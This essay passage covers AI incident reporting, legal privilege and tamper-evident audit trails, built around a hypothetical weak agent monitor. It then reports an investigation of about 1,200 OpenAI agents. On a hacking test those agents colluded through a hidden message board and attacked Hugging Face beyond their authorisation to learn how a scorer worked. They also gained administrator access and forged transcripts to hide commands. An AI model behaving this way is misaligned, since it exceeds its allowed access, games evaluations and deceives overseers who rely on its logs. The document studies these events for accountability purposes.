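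In 2025 Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries to draw lessons for general-purpose AI. They treated near misses, anonymity and the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as separate design decisions. That year, the expert group advising California's governor recommended that both developers and users report incidents. A Georgetown University research centre also argued that year for a compulsory scheme that collects standard facts about each incident.

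OpenAI's 2026 policy of letting any employee propose an incident for publication is a voluntary reporting system inside one company. Staff at other developers could also use an outside body modelled on NASA, and managers could not reject reports made to it. But there are so few leading developers that removing names may not hide who was involved. Someone reading about a large escape from a test environment in July 2026 would guess at once that it involved OpenAI.

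### What the customer would lose

Secrecy hurts injured people's cases, because a company's own analysis may be their best evidence. Rapoport and Teich (2023), in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation*, argue that the public should know the nature and legal consequences of wrongful conduct. They have represented crash victims, and Rapoport was lead counsel in the only Lexington case that went to trial. Defenders of a privilege reply that it hides only the report and leaves the facts available.

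In the monitor case, the customer would want the engineer's message about the 12 misses and a memo written after the accident explaining why the monitor failed. The table applies each system's rules to both documents, assuming the company launched without fixing the monitor and repaired it promptly after the accident.

| Rules borrowed from | Message before the launch | Memo after the accident |
|---|---|---|
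| NASA's reporting system | Available from the company's own files | Available from the company's own files |
| Airline programmes after Lexington | Available, perhaps under a confidentiality order | The same |
| Patient safety law | Probably withheld if the company made it for its protected system | The same |
| Lenders' self-tests | Available, because the company did not act on the result | Available, unless it reports a new test that the company acted on |
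| State environmental audits | Available in most such states, because the company did not fix the fault | Often withheld, because the company did |
| Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal | Available | Withheld, but the company must hand over specified facts |

The objection is strongest against the patient safety model. A company could put every test into the protected system from the start, withhold the log of the 60 trials along with the message, launch without fixing anything, and keep the protection. Under lenders' rules, the company would not get that advantage, but a competitor that found 12 misses and repaired its monitor would still be protected.

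The reply about facts is stronger for software than for medicine. Nobody can repeat an operation on a patient who has died, but the customer's expert could run 600 new trials on the old monitor if the company has kept it. The expert would need access and money, and might not think to test the multi-step actions the engineer had noticed. A judge could reduce the problem by ordering the company to describe the kinds of action it had tested.

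Testing the monitor again would show that it was weak, which might be enough to win compensation. It would not show that anyone at the company knew this before the launch, and the message may be the only proof that someone did. If the law kept the message out of court, the careless company would have much less reason to fear the consequences of launching with a monitor it knew was weak.

Schwarcz and colleagues avoid this by leaving work before the incident unprotected, but an AI company may be able to dispute when the incident began. A data breach usually has an intruder and a date. An AI developer could call a bad test result an "incident", open an investigation and claim the privilege before any customer had been harmed. For AI, the privilege would need a trigger outside the company's control, such as damage to someone else's property, and the company would have to disclose which managers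 had seen the test results and when.

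## Designing an audit trail that stays candid

A company can disclose which managers saw a test result only if someone recorded who saw it at the time. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, who approved the launch and whether anyone made emergency changes. In many real companies, they say, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A model card wouldn't answer these questions, because it describes a model at one point in time.

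One proposed audit trail records approvals, waivers and reasons next to the technical data, and it comes with free software for keeping it. The company still has to decide what its staff must write down.

### What the record must contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct a safety decision from the audit trail without interviewing anyone. The table shows an example for the monitor case, with invented dates. It assumes the internal rule mentioned earlier, that a monitor missing more than one dangerous action in ten needs a second monitor behind it.

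| Part of the record | Entry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the monitor catch enough dangerous actions for the agent to launch without a second monitor? | 2 March |
| Threshold | No more than 6 misses in 60. The head of safety set this limit. | 2 March |
| Raw result | 12 misses in 60, of which 9 involved several steps. This was the only run. Log attached. | 9 March |
| Doubts | Our own staff wrote all 60 actions, so the real miss rate could be higher. | 9 March |
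| Dissent | The engineer who ran the test opposes launching without a second monitor. Nobody has checked that customers keep backups. | 11 March |
| Decision and reason | Launch now and add a second monitor within three months. The first customers are few, and we expect them to have backups. | 12 March |
| Who decided | The head of product, after reading the result and the dissent | 12 March |
| What followed | The three months ended with no second monitor and no new approval. | 12 June |
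| | The agent wiped a customer's records in small steps. The monitor flagged none of them. | 12 November |

The head of safety set the threshold a week before the test, so nobody could pick a limit of 12 after seeing 12 misses. The record also has to list every run. A monitor that misses 20% of dangerous actions has about a 3% chance of passing this test with 6 misses or fewer. If the company ran the test ten times with fresh actions and filed only the best result, the chance of filing a pass would rise to about 27%, and the file would not show the other nine runs.

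Kierans and colleagues want developers to document how they trade off risks and why. In this record, a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to read the reason for launching, but a good reason is also the company's best defence. The June entry is worse for the company, because a manager had promised a second monitor and nobody built it. Many approval files would stop at 12 March, but a record that continued past the launch could have reminded someone in June to build the monitor, five months before the accident.

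### Showing that nobody has changed it

An audit trail is useful to outsiders only if the company can't quietly rewrite it after an accident. The usual safeguard is a hash chain. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from each entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.

In a toy version, each letter has a value, from 1 for A to 26 for Z. An entry's total is the sum of its letter values and any number that appears in it. Its fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of this total and 13 times the previous fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so zero takes the place of the previous fingerprint.

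| Entry | Total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit 6 | 69 | 0 × 13 + 69 = 69 | 069 |
| missed 12 | 81 | 69 × 13 + 81 = 978 | 978 |
| launch | 59 | 978 × 13 + 59 = 12,773 | 773 |

Suppose a manager later changes "missed 12" to "missed 2". The entry's total falls to 71, and its fingerprint should now be 968. The log still has 978, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch.

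The manager could replace the second fingerprint, 978, with 968. But the third fingerprint depends on the second, so the manager would also have to change it from 773 to 643, and then replace every later fingerprint in the log.

Someone with full control of the log can change an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it, and the forged chain will then pass every check. The only protection is to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the company can't alter it. If the company had sent the fingerprint 773 to an outside auditor on 12 March, the auditor would see that the log now ends in 643 and know that somebody had rewritten it. Sending the fingerprint gives away no secrets, because the auditor would learn nothing about the monitor from it.

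Real systems use much stronger fingerprints. In the toy version, "missed 12" and "missde 12" have the same total, so a forger could easily find a harmless-looking replacement. With a standard method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses SHA-256 and numbers the entries. Its checking tool recalculates the whole chain and reports where it first breaks and whether an entry is missing or altered. Operators can save the latest fingerprint in outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

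*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain, but says that trusted timestamping services or transparency logs, which are lists that anyone can check and nobody can edit, could also work. For an AI company, emailing the fingerprints to an auditor every day might be enough. The company could still rewrite anything it had added since the last email, so more frequent emails would leave fewer entries open to tampering.

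### What each design choice costs

The trail should hold findings and decisions, and lawyers' advice should go in a separate privileged file, much as companies run separate business and legal investigations after a data breach. Lawyers could still suggest better wording, but each edit would be a new entry and the original would stay, so readers could see whether a lawyer had removed the word "useless" or the count of 12. Under this design, the company would have no realistic chance of withholding the findings, and outsiders still couldn't see the advice. The trail could record that the head of product consulted a lawyer before deciding, because privilege does not usually cover that fact.

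Dissent is more likely to be recorded if every reviewer has to enter a view before the decision, even if it is only "no objection". An engineer with doubts then doesn't have to risk looking like a troublemaker by speaking up unprompted. But a named objector becomes an obvious witness in any lawsuit, and some reviewers may object to everything to protect themselves. Asking objectors what evidence would change their minds would make routine objections harder to write. If most launch files contain some disagreement, a jury may also be less shocked to find it in one.

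Companies can't keep everything forever, partly because logs contain customers' personal data. They should set deletion dates in advance by type of record, so that nobody decides whether to delete a record after reading it. A company might keep decision records for ten years, raw test logs for five and casual chat for a month, but it must stop deleting once it has reason to expect a lawsuit. Any fixed schedule will sometimes destroy evidence of a harm that appears late.

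Deleting an entry also breaks the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives companies two options. They can keep enough of the fingerprints to go on checking the chain, or accept a date before which nobody can check it. *aiAuthZ* takes the first option. It erases an old entry's content but keeps its fingerprint, and it logs the erasure as a new entry.

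A short entry can be guessed from its fingerprint even after its text is erased. If the company erased "missed 12 of 60", anyone with the fingerprint could try all 61 possible results and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a random string to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and erasing the string along with the text.

An auditor who holds only a log's fingerprint can prove that the log has changed but can't recover the original. A complete copy stored outside the company solves that, but it gives hackers another target, and a court can order the outside firm to produce it. Encrypting the copy and having a third party hold the key would reduce the risk from hackers.

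Independent evaluators can read the raw logs and judge whether the summaries are fair. They need time, technical help and the right to publish, and companies worry about losing trade secrets. METR has worked under these constraints at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will make some of these practices compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider and the business using the system must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. The provider must also keep its technical documentation for ten years after it puts the system on the market. Developers must test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, and the people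 responsible must date and sign the test reports.

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

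The July regulation also strengthens the EU's AI Office. The Office can order companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it considers necessary to check compliance, and it can fine them for refusing. This resembles the duty to preserve evidence in an American lawsuit, but the Office doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue.

The Act would cover about half of the record in the table. A signed test report would contain the threshold and the 12 misses, but the law doesn't clearly require the engineer's dissent or the manager's reason for launching. The agent in the example probably wouldn't count as high-risk unless the customer used it for something like hiring. If a company kept its operating logs for only six months, the logs from the first two months after launch would be gone by the time of the accident.

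### When software keeps the record

The engineer could avoid creating evidence by phoning a colleague instead of typing a message. This works less well with software, because an AI agent's actions are usually logged as it works, often with its written reasoning, and a monitor records its alerts. The engineer can stay silent about the 12 misses, but the test log still contains them. A company that wanted no record would have to switch the logging off, and a prudent audit policy would require it to record who made that decision and why.

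Automatic records don't help during an incident if nobody reads them. OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although software was recording what the agents did. Outsiders later learned a great deal from those records that OpenAI's staff could not have told them from memory.

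#### What METR could establish

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence, which included a copy of a message board that the agents had built inside Artifactory, a system that supplied the agents with software packages, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned.

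From these, METR worked out that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many of their tasks were impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

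The transcripts also showed that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Investigators of an ordinary company rarely get such direct evidence of what the participants knew.

#### Checking one record against another

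METR's most useful method for future auditors was to test whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It found three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

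OpenAI responded with a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a particular agent. Without the message board, METR could not have measured what was missing from the first set. METR had told OpenAI it was willing to publish with the smaller set as long as it described the gaps, and OpenAI later invited METR back to examine the rest.

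#### Gaps in the records

OpenAI had already lost some evidence. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation. Two days later it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages on an earlier board. The switch was a sensible repair, but if OpenAI had saved those messages first, METR could have studied how the agents' cooperation began. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

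The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when agents happened to check the clock. System resets had also wiped parts of many transcripts.

Some agents trying to fool the scorer learned to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

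A hash chain would not have exposed these fakes, because it shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the software recorded it, and these entries were false from the start. The best defence is to run the recording software where the agent can't reach it and keep a second, independent record to check the first against. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory by 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the message board for investigators. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board in a way that mattered, but storing a hash of the board outside the company each day would have given METR stronger grounds for that conclusion.

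METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, but found no sign of deliberate deception.

#### Terms of access

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with METR. The investigation excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, both of which would matter to a regulator or plaintiff. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

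METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had affected some of their judgement calls while drafting, although they stood by their conclusions. Outside investigators can therefore feel some of the same pressure as a company's own engineers.

Before publishing the report, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making it compulsory for severe incidents. Compulsory access would reduce METR's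 problem, because investigators who don't need an invitation have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### What no log can fix

An audit trail can't contain the result of a test that nobody ran, and better record-keeping doesn't remove a company's economic reasons for not running it. The company could require staff to list the tests they considered and rejected, but the list would miss any test that nobody thought of.

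People can also keep their worries off the record by raising them in conversation instead of in writing. Lawyers may later get them to testify about the conversation, as Mira Murati did about OpenAI's safety review, but only if someone sues and asks the right witness.

Finally, a company can set too lenient a threshold. If the head of safety had allowed 15 misses in 60, the monitor would have passed, and the company would have passed any audit against its own rules. The record would still help somebody who compared it with other companies' records, since it would show who chose the limit of 15 and when.

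### Could a fuller trail make people more cautious?

A permanent audit trail that names dissenters would probably make some people more cautious, because it gives an engineer more to worry about than a chat message does. Reviewers might all enter "no objection" and have the real argument by phone, leaving the company with a tamper-proof record that has no missing entries but misleads its readers.

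The interviews with data-breach lawyers suggest that fear of litigation would affect routine testing less than reports written after an accident. Automatic logs would also give people little reason to soften the test results. Fear would still affect what software doesn't record, especially opinions about how serious a result is and reasons for overruling someone.

A company can limit the damage to candor by keeping the compulsory part of the audit trail short. The record in the table is only a few sentences long, and staff could still argue in chat channels with fixed deletion dates, though some useful detail would be lost when the chats are deleted. A rule like Connecticut's limit on punitive damages might make people more willing to write down what the compulsory record leaves out.

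Outsiders could also measure how cautious the writers had become. An auditor could pick 100 serious failures at random from the automatic test logs and count how many appear in the written decision records, much as METR traced messages to transcripts. If the number fell from 90 to 50 after the company introduced the trail, staff would be leaving out more. Repeating the count each year would cost little and would not require asking staff whether they feared being sued.
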